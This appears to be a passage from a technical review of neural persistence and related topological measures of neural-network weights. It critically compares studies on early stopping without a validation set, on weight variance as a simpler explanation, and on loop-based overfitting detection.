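Rieck and colleagues first measured the neural persistence of perceptrons, networks with a single layer of weights, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They compared 100 trained perceptrons with 100 whose training had diverged, 100 random matrices with normally distributed entries and 100 with uniformly distributed entries. The trained perceptrons' neural persistence was clearly different from that of the other three groups, while the diverged perceptrons resembled the normal matrices. The researchers also trained some perceptrons properly, to about 91% accuracy, and others with an unsuitable learning rate, to between 38% and 65%. Neural persistence separated these two groups, but the clustering coefficient, a traditional measure of how densely a graph's neighbourhoods connect, did not. The groups differ so much that training accuracy would probably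 have separated them too.

A harder test compares networks that all learned the task. Rieck and colleagues trained 150 networks with two hidden layers of 650 neurons on MNIST. Of these, 50 were unmodified, 50 used batch normalisation (which standardises a layer's inputs within each batch) and 50 used dropout at a rate of 50%. Both techniques usually improve generalisation, and both raised the mean normalised neural persistence. Dropout raised it more, matching the pattern in test accuracy.

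However, three groups can fall in the same order by chance one time in six, regardless of how many networks each contains. Girrbach and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 networks per group and found the same separation on MNIST, but no clear separation on Fashion-MNIST. They think the original result is an artefact of MNIST.

Neural persistence also depends on the dataset and the network's depth. When Rieck and colleagues trained the same architecture 100 times on each of the two datasets, the distributions of neural persistence had similar shapes, but one was shifted relative to the other. On MNIST, adding hidden layers of 20 neurons first increased the spread of values between runs and then reduced it. A neural persistence of 0.6, for example, therefore has no fixed meaning across datasets or architectures.

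### Stopping without a validation set

A network trained for too long can start to fit peculiarities of its training examples, which lowers its test accuracy. Early stopping ends training before this happens. Engineers usually hold back a validation set, measure the loss on it regularly, and stop when the loss has not improved for a set time, called the patience. They often ignore the first few epochs, called the burn-in, so that training doesn't stop before the network has learned anything.

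Rieck and colleagues replace the validation loss with mean normalised neural persistence for early stopping. Their algorithm stores the highest value so far and counts how many consecutive values have not exceeded it. Training stops when this count reaches a preset limit, called the patience.

Rieck and colleagues trained 100 networks on Fashion-MNIST and recorded the validation loss and neural persistence every quarter of an epoch. For each of 625 combinations of patience and burn-in, they worked out when each rule would have stopped each run, then compared the two rules' median stopping epoch and median test accuracy. If a rule never triggered, they counted the run as stopping at the end of training. The table shows the average difference between the rules, and negative numbers mean that neural persistence stopped earlier or reached lower accuracy. They ran only 10 repetitions on CIFAR-10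 and 5 on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

| Dataset | Stopping epoch | Accuracy (points) | Accuracy without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.53 | −0.08 | 86.72% |
| MNIST | +0.17 | −0.06 | 96.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.33 | −1.13 | 52.19% |
| IMDB | −1.68 | +0.07 | 87.35% |

On Fashion-MNIST, stopping with neural persistence ended training about half an epoch earlier and lowered accuracy by 0.08 points, which is negligible given that the final accuracy of these networks varied by ±0.43 points. But such a small difference also suggests that test accuracy changes very little around the stopping point, and that many other rules would do about as well. A burn-in is essential, since combining no burn-in with the shortest patience lowered accuracy by 21 points on IMDB. Rieck and colleagues left that result out of their scatterplot because it would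 have hidden the others.

Rieck and colleagues also tried the *p*-norm of all the weights as a substitute that takes less computation. The norm never triggered the stopping rule, and they conclude that neural persistence contains information that the norm lacks. However, Girrbach and colleagues found that another substitute, the variance of the weights, works about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training.

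Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the detailed Fashion-MNIST results, although they used the original code for neural persistence and followed suggestions from Rieck and colleagues. They suspect that differences in the trained networks, such as their settings, explain this. In their own experiments on more architectures, stopping based on neural persistence ended training 0.68 epochs later than stopping based on validation loss on Fashion-MNIST and 1.76 epochs later on MNIST, and accuracy was about 0.03 points higher on both. On EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to the digits, it ended training 0.91 epochs earlier and accuracy was 0.19 points higher. The two groups therefore disagree about whether neural persistence saves training time, but agree that it reduces accuracy little or not at all on these simple image datasets.

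### Few or mislabelled examples

The main advantage of the rule is that it frees the validation examples for training. The comparison above does not use this advantage, because Rieck and colleagues trained on the same examples under both rules to compare only when the rules stop training. A separate experiment tests the rules when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. It uses networks with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 200 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and averages ten runs for each condition. Under the neural persistence rule, the networks train on all available examples, while the validation rule sets 20% aside.

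When Rieck and colleagues kept only a small fraction of the data, neural persistence stopped training later than the validation rule and reached slightly higher test accuracy. With few examples, each epoch contains few optimiser steps, so a rule that waits a fixed number of epochs can stop before the network has learned enough. The extra 20% of training data may also explain part of the gain. A better baseline is a rule based on training loss, which can use the same extra data. This rule matched neural persistence except on the smallest datasets, and trained for less time on average. Rieck and colleagues advise against using training loss because its stability depends on the batch size.

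They also shuffled a fraction of the labels in both the training and the validation data. When most labels were wrong, the validation rule triggered late or not at all, and the network overfitted and did badly on the correctly labelled test set. The neural persistence rule still stopped training at about the same time. This is the strongest result in its favour, because real datasets may contain many wrong labels, and a validation set with wrong labels is a poor guide to when to stop. However, the experiment covered only two easy image datasets, and it does not show that neural persistence can detect wrong labels.

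### Three negative results

Neural persistence does not rank networks by accuracy. Rieck and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST with networks of three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Before training, networks initialised with a standard method had a mean normalised neural persistence of about 0.38, while those initialised with many tiny weights and a few large ones had about 0.90. Both kinds classified about 10% of images correctly at that point, the same as random guessing.

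After training, the two groups reached similar ranges of accuracy, and Rieck and colleagues found no correlation between neural persistence and validation accuracy in either group. Among the networks that started with high neural persistence, those that finished with a value between 0.90 and 0.95 had accuracies from 0.098, which is no better than guessing, to 0.863, which is nearly as good as the larger networks in the table above. The experiment varied the starting weights and kept the architecture and dataset fixed, so differences in depth or width can't have hidden a correlation.

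Convolutional layers are the second problem, because the exact calculation is slow for them. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. Rieck and colleagues represent each filter as a large layer graph in which every weight appears once for each output position. The exact calculation took 8.77 seconds per filter, or about five hours for one check of the 2,080 filters in their network. They therefore derived an approximation that takes 0.00038 seconds per filter, or less than one second in total.

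In the approximation, the deaths are mostly the filter's largest weights, each repeated once per output position. When the layer's input and output have similar sizes, two or three weights account for almost all the deaths, so the diagram contains very little information about the filter. On Fashion-MNIST, using the neural persistence of the first convolutional layer as a stopping rule lowered accuracy by up to 4 points from a final accuracy of 91.73%, and no combination of patience and burn-in improved accuracy. Using the second convolutional layer, or both, did not help. A few runs with the exact calculation gave the same results, so the approximation did not cause the poor results.

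The stopping rule was unreliable on CIFAR-10 even with fully connected layers. Some combinations of patience and burn-in gained almost 10 points of accuracy over stopping on validation loss, while others trained for up to 15 epochs longer out of a total of 80. On Fashion-MNIST, neural persistence rose and then changed direction or levelled off at a clear point, but in some CIFAR-10 runs it kept rising slowly. The fully connected networks reached only about 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Rieck and colleagues suspect that the rule is unreliable when an architecture can't learn the dataset. This would restrict it to cases where training already works fairly well. The rule also did badly on convolutional layers, which are common in modern image classifiers.

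### Why the rule works without a ranking

The stopping rule compares a network's neural persistence only with its own earlier values. Suppose neural persistence rises from 0.38 to 0.54 in one network and from 0.90 to 0.94 in another by epoch 12, and then stays constant in both. With a patience of three epochs, both runs stop at epoch 15. Ranking the networks by neural persistence would put the second far ahead, but it was already far ahead before training.

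The rule requires even less than this example suggests, because Rieck and colleagues set no minimum increase, so only the order of the values within a run matters. Adding a constant to all the values in a run, doubling them or squaring them leaves the stopping epoch unchanged. If each network's values were shifted by a different constant, perhaps depending on its initial weights, width or dataset, the networks could rank in any order and every run would still stop at the right time. The architecture, data and learning rate are also fixed within a run, so differences in them can't produce a false signal.

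The rule works only if neural persistence stops rising at roughly the epoch when test accuracy stops improving. A plateau shows that the strongest connections have settled relative to the largest weight, which is evidence that training has converged but not that the solution is good. The rule will stop even a network that settles at 10% accuracy. The rule fails if the weights never settle, as in some of the CIFAR-10 runs, or if test accuracy peaks long before they do. Success at early stopping is therefore weak evidence that a measure predicts generalisation, since any quantity that rises during training and levels off at about the right time would also succeed.

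*Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) directly measures how much a network's organisation changes between epochs. After every epoch, the method computes how strongly the activations of each pair of neurons correlate and uses these correlations as edge strengths. It then removes the maximum spanning tree and sorts the strengths of the remaining edges, each of which closes a loop. The change is the sum of the differences between this sorted list and the previous epoch's list. Training stops when the sum has not fallen by more than a chosen amount for a set number of epochs.

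With 5% of the data for training and 5% for validation, this rule stopped about three epochs earlier than validation loss on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and gained 1.57 and 0.70 points of accuracy, respectively. In a second comparison on MNIST, it lost 0.73 points. The choice of distance also matters. When Wu and colleagues instead used a standard distance between persistence diagrams, training on MNIST ran about 22 epochs longer than with validation loss, and accuracy was 2.70 points higher in the first comparison. A rule based on change avoids having to compare levels between networks, but it still requires choosing the distance, patience and threshold, and there is no obvious way to check those choices without a validation set.

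## Neural persistence compared with weight variance

Girrbach and colleagues argue that, in most layers of a deep network, neural persistence measures little more than the variance of the weights. They compute both measures from the same connection strengths, divided by the largest absolute weight in the network.

### Each neuron's strongest connection

Neural persistence has bounds that depend only on each neuron's strongest connection. In a weight matrix with a row for each input neuron and a column for each output neuron, these connections are the largest entries in each row and column.

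For the lower bound, choose any neuron as the root of the maximum spanning tree. Exactly one tree edge then leads to each other neuron from the direction of the root, and this edge can't be stronger than that neuron's strongest connection. Each lifetime is therefore at least 1 minus the strength of that connection. The surviving component has a lifetime of 1, which is enough to cover the root. The lower bound is

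*L* = [ Σ (1 − *r*)^*p* + Σ (1 − *c*)^*p* ]^(1/*p*)

where *r* runs over the row maxima and *c* over the column maxima.

The upper bound uses the fact that every neuron's strongest connection belongs to the tree. If an input and an output share their strongest connection, this identifies one edge instead of two, so part of the tree remains unknown. The bound assigns each unknown edge a strength of 0, which gives it the longest possible lifetime.

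In the six-weight layer from the previous section, the row maxima are 1 and 0.7 and the column maxima are 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The lower bound is √0.77 = 0.88 and the upper bound is √1.77 = 1.33. The upper bound equals the true value because both inputs have their strongest connection to the same output, *x*. Girrbach and colleagues also generated 10,000 random matrices with 50 to 500 rows and columns. The lower bound was off by 0.004 on average and 0.043 at worst, and the upper bound by 0.021 on average and 0.441 at worst. In large layers, neural persistence is therefore close to a summary of the row and column maxima.

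### The same six weights in two arrangements

Row and column maxima depend on where the large weights are as well as on how large they are. Both of these layers contain the strengths 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, with a variance of 0.10:

| Arrangement | Input | *x* | *y* | *z* | Neural persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| | B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| Rows | A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 |
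| | B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |

In the block arrangement, the four largest weights connect only A, B, *x* and *y*. The fourth closes a loop, and the tree has to use an edge of strength 0.2 to reach *z*. In the row arrangement, the four largest weights connect all five neurons, so they form the tree, and no arrangement can give a lower value.

The six weights can give only these two values. Of the 720 ways to place them, 144 put the two weakest in the same column and give 1.33, and the other 576 give 1.14. Shuffling the block arrangement would therefore usually lower its value.

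Girrbach and colleagues call this factor the spatial concentration of large weights. The row arrangement is also concentrated in one sense, since the three largest weights all belong to A, but they connect A to three different outputs. Neural persistence rises when some neurons have no strong connection. Suppose a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 1,000 connections of strength 1 and 9,000 of strength 0. The variance is the same however these connections are arranged. If the strong connections are spread at random, almost every neuron has about ten of them, and the normalised neural persistence is 0.07. If they fill ten rows, the other 90 inputs have none, and the value is 0.68.

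### Why variance matters

Girrbach and colleagues fitted four families of distributions to about 5,000 trained weight matrices, and the best fits were mostly skewed, with many weak connections and a few strong ones. In such distributions, the mean and variance tend to fall together. When they fall, each neuron's strongest connection tends to be weaker, so the lifetimes are longer. Neural persistence therefore rises as the variance falls.

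The relationship between neural persistence and weight variance is a pattern seen in trained weights, not a mathematical identity. If every weight were 1, the variance would be 0 and the neural persistence of a large layer would also be close to 0.

Girrbach and colleagues tested the effects of variance and concentration on 2,000 synthetic square matrices at each of three sizes (50, 100 and 250 rows). They scored concentration by ordering the rows and columns by mean strength, then computing Kendall's tau between each entry's position and its strength. At each size, a linear regression on the log variance and this score explained about 89% of the variation in neural persistence.

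### Shuffling the weights of trained networks

For trained networks, Girrbach and colleagues combined the following settings:

- two, three or four layers of weights
- hidden layers of 50, 100, 250 or 650 neurons
- ReLU or tanh units (tanh squashes its input to between −1 and 1)
- MNIST, EMNIST or Fashion-MNIST as the dataset

They trained each combination from 20 random seeds, for a total of 1,440 networks. They also trained 20 linear classifiers, which have a single layer of weights, on each dataset. Every run lasted 40 epochs and used the Adam optimiser, without dropout, batch normalisation or weight decay.

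They then shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which preserves the variance, and recomputed its neural persistence.

In linear classifiers, shuffling changed neural persistence by much more than the typical variation between seeds, which was below 0.02. Large weights in these classifiers mark informative pixels, so they fall in similar places in every run. The change was smallest on Fashion-MNIST, perhaps because informative pixels are more spread out in images of clothes than in images of digits or letters.

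For the deeper networks, Girrbach and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. Each test compared the values from 20 seeds before and after shuffling, for one layer and one combination of settings.

| Layer | Dataset | Tests that found a difference |
|---|---|---|
| First | EMNIST | 21 of 24 |
| First | Fashion-MNIST | 19 of 24 |
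| First | MNIST | 20 of 24 |
| All later layers | all three | 0 of 144 |

The test could miss a small but consistent change because it has only 20 values per group and treats the groups as independent, although each shuffled matrix comes from a trained one. The size of the changes is better evidence. In later layers, most changes were below 0.02, about the same as the difference between two seeds. The arrangement of the weights may therefore have an effect in later layers, but it would be too small to matter for comparing networks.

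### How much the variance explains

Among linear classifiers trained on the same dataset, the logarithm of the weight variance explained about 99% of the variation in neural persistence. Using the same dataset matters because it largely determines which weights are large, so the arrangement of the weights stays roughly the same across classifiers.

Deep networks gave similar results. Girrbach and colleagues fitted a separate line to the 20 networks in each of the 72 combinations of settings. The logarithm of the weight variance explained between 93.3% and 99.9% of the variation in neural persistence, and more than 96% for all but one combination.

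The shared scaling may account for part of this fit. Networks that differ only in their random seed probably have similar weight distributions, but their largest weights may differ more. Dividing by a larger maximum shrinks all the other strengths, which lowers the variance and raises neural persistence. If so, the largest absolute weight alone might predict neural persistence well within one architecture.

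Such a close fit limits what neural persistence can add as a predictor. Suppose neural persistence has a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with the generalisation gap among networks of one architecture, and log-variance explains 99% of the variance in neural persistence. Log-variance's correlation with the gap must then lie between −0.41 and −0.58, so the two would predict the gap about equally well. Girrbach and colleagues did not measure either quantity's correlation with the gap in their experiments.

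### Variance as a stopping rule

Girrbach and colleagues compared stopping rules based on variance, neural persistence and validation error, using burn-in periods of 0 to 25 epochs and patience of 1 to 10 epochs. The table shows the variance rule's results minus those of each other rule, with accuracy differences in percentage points.

| Dataset | Epochs, against neural persistence | Accuracy | Epochs, against validation error | Accuracy |
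|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | +2.33 | +0.014 | +1.43 | +0.204 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +1.31 | +0.019 | +1.99 | +0.050 |
| MNIST | +1.60 | +0.002 | +3.35 | +0.034 |

Training with the variance rule lasted about two epochs longer on average than with either alternative and reached almost the same accuracy. Variance and neural persistence also gave similar results when used to compare networks trained with dropout, batch normalisation or neither, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

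In *Caveats of Neural Persistence in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop version of the work, Girrbach et al. (2023) ask whether simpler methods could give the same benefits, since neural persistence takes a lot of computation for large matrices. For networks of the size in these experiments, saving computation is a weak reason to prefer variance. Sorting 266,200 weights takes roughly 5 million operations, while the forward passes alone for one epoch on 60,000 images take about 16 billion multiplications. Two extra epochs therefore use far more computation than variance saves. The stronger reason to prefer variance is that it explains more simply why the rule works.

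This result also weakens the argument that Rieck and colleagues drew from the weight norm, which never triggered their rule. The norm may have failed where variance works because the norm of the raw weights can keep growing throughout training, especially without weight decay, but dividing by the largest weight cancels any growth that all the weights share.

### Deep graph persistence

Girrbach and colleagues responded to the problem with a new measure, deep graph persistence, which covers the whole network with one spanning tree. It has four steps:

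1. In each layer, subtract the mean weight and divide by the standard deviation. Then take absolute values and divide by the largest one in the network.
2. For every input and output of the network, consider all the paths between them that pass through each layer once. Score each path by its weakest edge.
3. Give the pair the score of its best path.
4. Treat these scores as the edge strengths of a single layer that connects inputs directly to outputs, and compute neural persistence from its maximum spanning tree.

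An example network has inputs A and B, hidden neurons *p* and *q*, and outputs *x* and *y*. After step 1, the first-layer strengths are 0.8 for A–*p*, 0.5 for A–*q*, 0.4 for B–*p* and 0.7 for B–*q*, and the second-layer strengths are 1.0 for *p*–*x*, 0.2 for *p*–*y*, 0.1 for *q*–*x* and 0.7 for *q*–*y*.

| Pair | Weakest edge through *p* | Weakest edge through *q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–*x* | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
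| A–*y* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B–*x* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B–*y* | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The tree uses the scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, which give lifetimes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Including the surviving component, the squared lifetimes add up to 1.38, so the value is 1.17, or 0.68 after normalisation. A large network has far too many paths to list, but a program can work backwards from the outputs and store only the best score for each pair.

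Standardising the weights has no effect on a single layer whose weights average zero, because dividing by the standard deviation and then by the maximum gives the same strengths as dividing by the maximum alone. It is meant to balance the layers, since otherwise one very large weight in one layer makes the connections in all the others look weak.

Girrbach and colleagues found that deep graph persistence, unlike neural persistence, had no visible relationship with weight variance among the 1,440 trained networks. During training, neural persistence and variance changed together in most networks, while the correlations between deep graph persistence and variance differed widely between networks, with no consistent pattern.

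However, removing this dependence did not produce a better stopping rule. Deep graph persistence stopped training 1.04 epochs earlier than neural persistence on EMNIST, 2.25 epochs earlier on MNIST, and at about the same time on Fashion-MNIST. Test accuracy differed by at most 0.006 points. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it remains difficult to assess generalisation, or even convergence, from the weights alone.

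The new measure was more useful for detecting corrupted inputs. Girrbach and colleagues multiplied each weight by the activation entering it, so that every image gave its own tree. They then tested whether the trees from a batch of images differed from those of clean images. With batches of 100 MNIST images and added Gaussian noise, an earlier method that builds one tree per layer detected the corruption 37% of the time. Standardising the layers raised this to 75%, and using whole-network paths without standardising raised it to 68%. Deep graph persistence, which combines the two, reached 79%. The gain from standardising alone supports the diagnosis that differences in weight scale had obscured useful information. But when the researchers blacked out random pixels, the earlier method did slightly better, at 62% against 58%. Detecting noisy images is also a different problem from predicting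 the generalisation gap, and it requires data.

### Comparing networks of different width and depth

The close fit between neural persistence and weight variance holds for networks of the same width and depth. The fitted line shifts with the size of the weight matrices, so two networks with equal variance but different widths can have different neural persistence. Girrbach and colleagues therefore included only networks with three or four layers and hidden layers of 250 or 650 neurons when they pooled several architectures. Anyone who finds a correlation between neural persistence and the generalisation gap across many widths has to control for both width and variance.

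The arrangement of the weights affects neural persistence in the first layer, but hardly at all in later ones. The first layer makes up half of the average over layers in a two-layer network and a quarter in a four-layer network, so the arrangement affects the average less in deeper networks.

A deeper network also has more layers in which an unusually large weight can occur, and one such weight rescales the whole network. If the largest weight were in another layer and doubled, every strength in the six-weight block arrangement would halve. The layer's normalised neural persistence would rise from 0.67 to 0.84 and the variance of its strengths would fall to a quarter of its previous value, although none of its own weights had changed.

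Deep graph persistence avoids some of these problems because its final matrix has one row per input and one column per output (784 by 10 on MNIST), whatever the hidden layers look like. But the scores can still depend on the architecture. A network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons has 250 paths between each input and output, and one with three such layers has 15.6 million. The deeper network has more chances of containing a strong path, but each of its paths has more edges that could be weak. These effects may not cancel, so comparisons across depth would still need testing.

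### Replies and later measures

The strongest remaining case for neural persistence comes from Girrbach and colleagues' own results. In linear classifiers and most first layers, it captures how the large weights are arranged, which variance cannot. They consider neural persistence more relevant to linear classifiers than to deep networks. There seems to be no published rebuttal of the variance result, and later researchers have mostly applied persistence to other objects.

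The stopping rule of Wu and colleagues uses correlations between activations, which do not change when a neuron's activations are all multiplied by the same positive number. Weight variance is therefore not an obvious explanation for the rule's results, but comparing the correlations without any topology might produce similar ones. With 400 hidden neurons, the maximum spanning tree that the rule removes contains only 399 of the 79,800 pairs, so the rule is close to comparing two sorted lists of all the correlations. Running it on the full lists would show whether removing the tree makes a difference.

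Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, treats each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights. He notes that the variance result does not show that these point clouds have the same limitation, but takes it as a reason to control for scale and include simple baselines. He trained 15 networks on Fashion-MNIST, five with correct labels, five with fixed random labels and five with labels reshuffled every epoch. A classifier then predicted the label type from measurements in the first five epochs. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy, and the classifier reached 60.0% with topological features, 66.7% with simpler ones such as weight norms, loss and distances between points, and 60.0% with both. The difference is one network out of 15, so the experiment can't show which set of features is better. The classifier also had 1,090 topological features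 and only 12 training examples per test, which makes overfitting likely.

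## Persistence of the whole weight graph and of neurons' weight vectors

Neural persistence uses one layer at a time and only connected components (H0). Other researchers have combined several layers into one graph, or compared neurons by their incoming weights, and have computed loops (H1) as well as components.

### One diagram for the whole network

In *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) build one graph from all the weights and compute its persistence diagram after every training step. A connection of weight *w* enters the filtration at 1 − |*w*|/*w*max, where *w*max is the largest absolute weight, so the strongest connections come first. Positive weights become forward edges and negative weights become backward edges. The researchers then build the directed flag complex,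 which fills in every group of neurons whose members all connect to one another in a consistent order, and compute its H0, H1, H2 and H3.

In the networks the researchers trained, connections run only between neighbouring layers, so no three neurons all connect to one another. H2 and H3 are therefore empty, and a loop never dies once it has formed. The direction of an edge would matter only inside a triangle, so the sign of a weight has no effect on the diagram. The researchers give these loops a death value of 1 and discard all features with lifetimes below 0.01.

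Each connection therefore either merges two components or starts a loop. The MNIST network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 10 outputs, which makes 1,818 neurons and 668,672 weights. The spanning tree has 1,817 edges, and the other 99.7% of the connections each start a loop with a lifetime of |*w*|/*w*max. H1 is therefore a list of connection strengths, and comparing histograms of the scaled weights would probably work about as well. It would also take far less time and memory, since the experiments took about seven days on a machine with 1.5 terabytes of memory.

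Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues measure the distance between the diagrams of consecutive training steps. The standard distance, which pairs up the points of two diagrams and adds the distances between partners, is too slow to compute for diagrams of this size, so they turn each diagram into a function in two ways. The silhouette is a weighted average of tent-shaped functions, one over each feature's interval from birth to death. The heat method places a point source of heat at each point, lets the heat spread for a fixed time, and subtracts the mirror image across the diagonal, so that short-lived features nearly cancel out.

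### Two curves that rise and flatten

The experiments cover MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and Reuters (news articles sorted by topic). For the two CIFAR datasets, the researchers also trained fully connected layers on top of frozen convolutional layers. They varied one setting at a time, including layer size, learning rate and dropout, and ran each configuration with five seeds. For each run, they computed the Pearson correlation between the running total of the distances and validation accuracy, using 20 points.

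| Network | Mean correlation | Lowest for any setting (heat distance) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Reuters | 0.62 | −0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, frozen convolutional layers | 0.42 | −0.37 |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 0.84 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, frozen convolutional layers | 0.61 | −0.13 |

Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues state that all the means exceed 0.8, but three of the six do not. Even the high correlations are weak evidence, because a running total of distances can't fall and flattens as the weights settle, while validation accuracy usually rises and flattens too. For example, if one curve closes half of the remaining gap to its limit in each epoch and an unrelated curve closes a fifth, their Pearson correlation over 20 epochs is 0.88, almost the same as the MNIST mean.

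Training runs are informative when validation accuracy does not simply rise and flatten. On CIFAR-100 with frozen convolutional layers, the correlation fell from 0.95 with a dropout rate of 0.8 to 0.67 with 0.4, 0.30 with 0.2 and −0.05 without dropout. Networks without dropout are the most likely to overfit, so their validation accuracy probably peaked early and then stalled or fell while the total kept rising. If so, the measure fails during overfitting, when an engineer most needs a warning.

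Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues attribute the low correlations to extreme settings, in which the network doesn't learn properly, and to the frozen layers, which the graph leaves out. But training without dropout is not extreme, and neither is a hidden layer of 32 neurons, which gave a correlation of −0.37 on CIFAR-10. The frozen layers may explain part of the difference, but the Reuters networks had no frozen layers, and their correlations averaged only 0.62.

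Some evidence suggests that the distance follows learning. With only four neurons per layer on MNIST, the network could not learn the task and the total distance did not level off. Changing the order of the training examples hardly changed the curve. However, when the learning rate varied, the diagram sometimes converged before validation accuracy did, so a stopping rule based on it would have ended training too early. The researchers suggest a time-series analysis as a next step. Correlating epoch-to-epoch changes would remove much of the shared trend, and the total size of the weight updates would be a natural baseline.

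Every correlation in these experiments compares different moments of the same run. The researchers did not test whether the final total ranks different networks by accuracy or by generalisation gap.

### Loops that span two layers

A loop can die if the graph also contains indirect connections. Watanabe and Yamana (2021), in *Topological Measurement of Deep Neural Networks Using Persistent Homology*, add these connections using a score, called relevance, for how much one neuron contributes to another. They set negative weights to 0 and divide each positive weight by the sum of the positive weights entering the same neuron, so incoming weights of 3, 1 and −2 give relevances of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The relevance of an indirect connection is the product of the relevances along its path, or the largest such product if several paths join the two neurons.

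Suppose neuron A feeds neurons B and D with relevances 0.6 and 0.75, and these feed neuron C with relevances 0.5 and 0.4. When the threshold falls to 0.4, the last of the four direct connections appears and closes the loop A–B–C–D. Both indirect paths from A to C have a relevance of 0.3, so when the threshold reaches 0.3, A connects to C, two triangles fill in and the loop dies.

Watanabe (2022), in *A Study of Inner Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, uses these loops to detect overfitting in networks without their training data. The method draws on the idea that dropout may prevent overfitting by stopping neurons from relying too much on one another. Watanabe reasons that neurons which do rely on one another form long-lasting loops, so an overfitted network should have few short-lived ones. To limit the computation, he uses only two successive layers of weights and the neurons they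 connect. He lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.0000001 in 64 steps, nine for each factor of ten, and counts the loops that last ten steps or fewer.

He trained one network at each of four dropout rates on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN. The table orders these eight networks by the share of short-lived loops in their fully connected layers. It also lists the number of positive weights in the last layer and the variance of their relevances.

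| Dataset | Dropout | Short-lived loops | Positive weights | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0% | 1,871 | 0.00001 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1,163 | 0.00005 |
| SVHN | 0 | 0.8% | 1,064 | 0.00008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 15.1% | 321 | 0.0013 |
| SVHN | 0.2 | 18.2% | 255 | 0.0023 |
| SVHN | 0.4 | 41.1% | 121 | 0.0071 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 59.1% | 64 | 0.024 |
| SVHN | 0.6 | 73.5% | 21 | 0.098 |

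The best evidence for the measure comes from comparing the two networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.2, which the dropout rate alone cannot distinguish. The CIFAR-10 network overfitted, and 0.1% of its loops were short-lived. The SVHN network did not overfit, and its share was 18.2%. However, ranking all eight networks by the number of positive weights or by the variance gives the same order as ranking them by their share of short-lived loops, and neither requires any topology.

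The construction suggests why. The relevances entering an output neuron add up to 1, so they are larger when fewer weights are positive. With ten outputs, the average relevance in the last layer is about 0.005 when 1,871 weights are positive and about 0.16 when 64 are. A loop like A–B–C–D dies when the threshold reaches the product of a relevance in the first layer and one in the last, so a larger relevance in the last layer makes the loop die sooner after it forms.

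Watanabe argues that such statistics do not carry over to other architectures. A network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, had 2,892 positive weights in its last layer at a dropout rate of 0.6, more than the overfitted CIFAR-10 network. But with 200 outputs, it had about 14 positive weights per output, compared with 187 in the CIFAR-10 network. He also finds the change in variance too small to be useful in convolutional layers. Yet among the same eight networks, the variance in the first of the two convolutional layers agrees with the share of short-lived loops on 27 of the 28 pairs.

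Width also affects the measure. In an earlier experiment, fully connected layers with 8.6 times as many weights produced between 8.6 and 9.3 times as many loops. Watanabe therefore shrinks wider networks to a common size by keeping the neurons with the largest total positive weight into the next layer. Shrinking them strengthened the Pearson correlation between the share of short-lived loops and the generalisation gap from −0.44 to −0.64 among 12 CIFAR-10 networks of three widths, and from −0.66 to −0.89 among 12 Tiny ImageNet networks. But there were only four networks of each width, one per dropout rate, and he does not report how well the dropout rate alone predicts the gap.

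The share of short-lived loops isn't enough by itself to identify the best network. On CIFAR-10, a dropout rate of 0.4 gave the best result, but the share was highest at 0.6, where accuracy had fallen by more than ten points. Watanabe suggests that the total number of loops could indicate underfitting, because it fell as dropout rose, but leaves the question of how to balance the two measures to future work.

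### Neurons as points

Gogulapati treats neurons as points instead of building a graph of connections, and applies the Vietoris–Rips filtration to them. A component is a group of neurons with similar incoming weights. A loop is a ring of neurons in which each resembles its neighbours more than those across the ring. It is not a cycle of connections. He also scales every weight vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The H1 figures below use this version.

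His 15 networks each have five hidden layers and trained for 100 epochs. For each of five seeds, three networks started from the same weights and trained on the images in the same order, one with each type of label (correct, fixed random or reshuffled). Reshuffled labels are both uninformative and unstable, so comparing them only with correct labels would mix two effects. Fixed random labels help separate these effects because they are uninformative but stable.

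His main comparison uses H1 in the third hidden layer. He sums the lifetimes of all loops and averages this sum over training. The table shows means over the five seeds, with training accuracy measured on the labels each network received.

| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.51% | 89.39% | 10.12 | 4.36 |
| Fixed random | 67.94% | 10.29% | 57.65 | 2.74 |
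| Reshuffled | 10.00% | 10.00% | 0.00 | 2.58 |

H1 was higher with correct labels than with either kind of random labels in all five pairs, but the smallest p-value this design allows is 0.0625. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this extreme if each one were equally likely to be positive or negative. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns, and only two, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/32. After correction for the study's seven comparisons, it becomes 0.4375. If there had been nine seeds and all had agreed, the corrected value would have been below 0.05.

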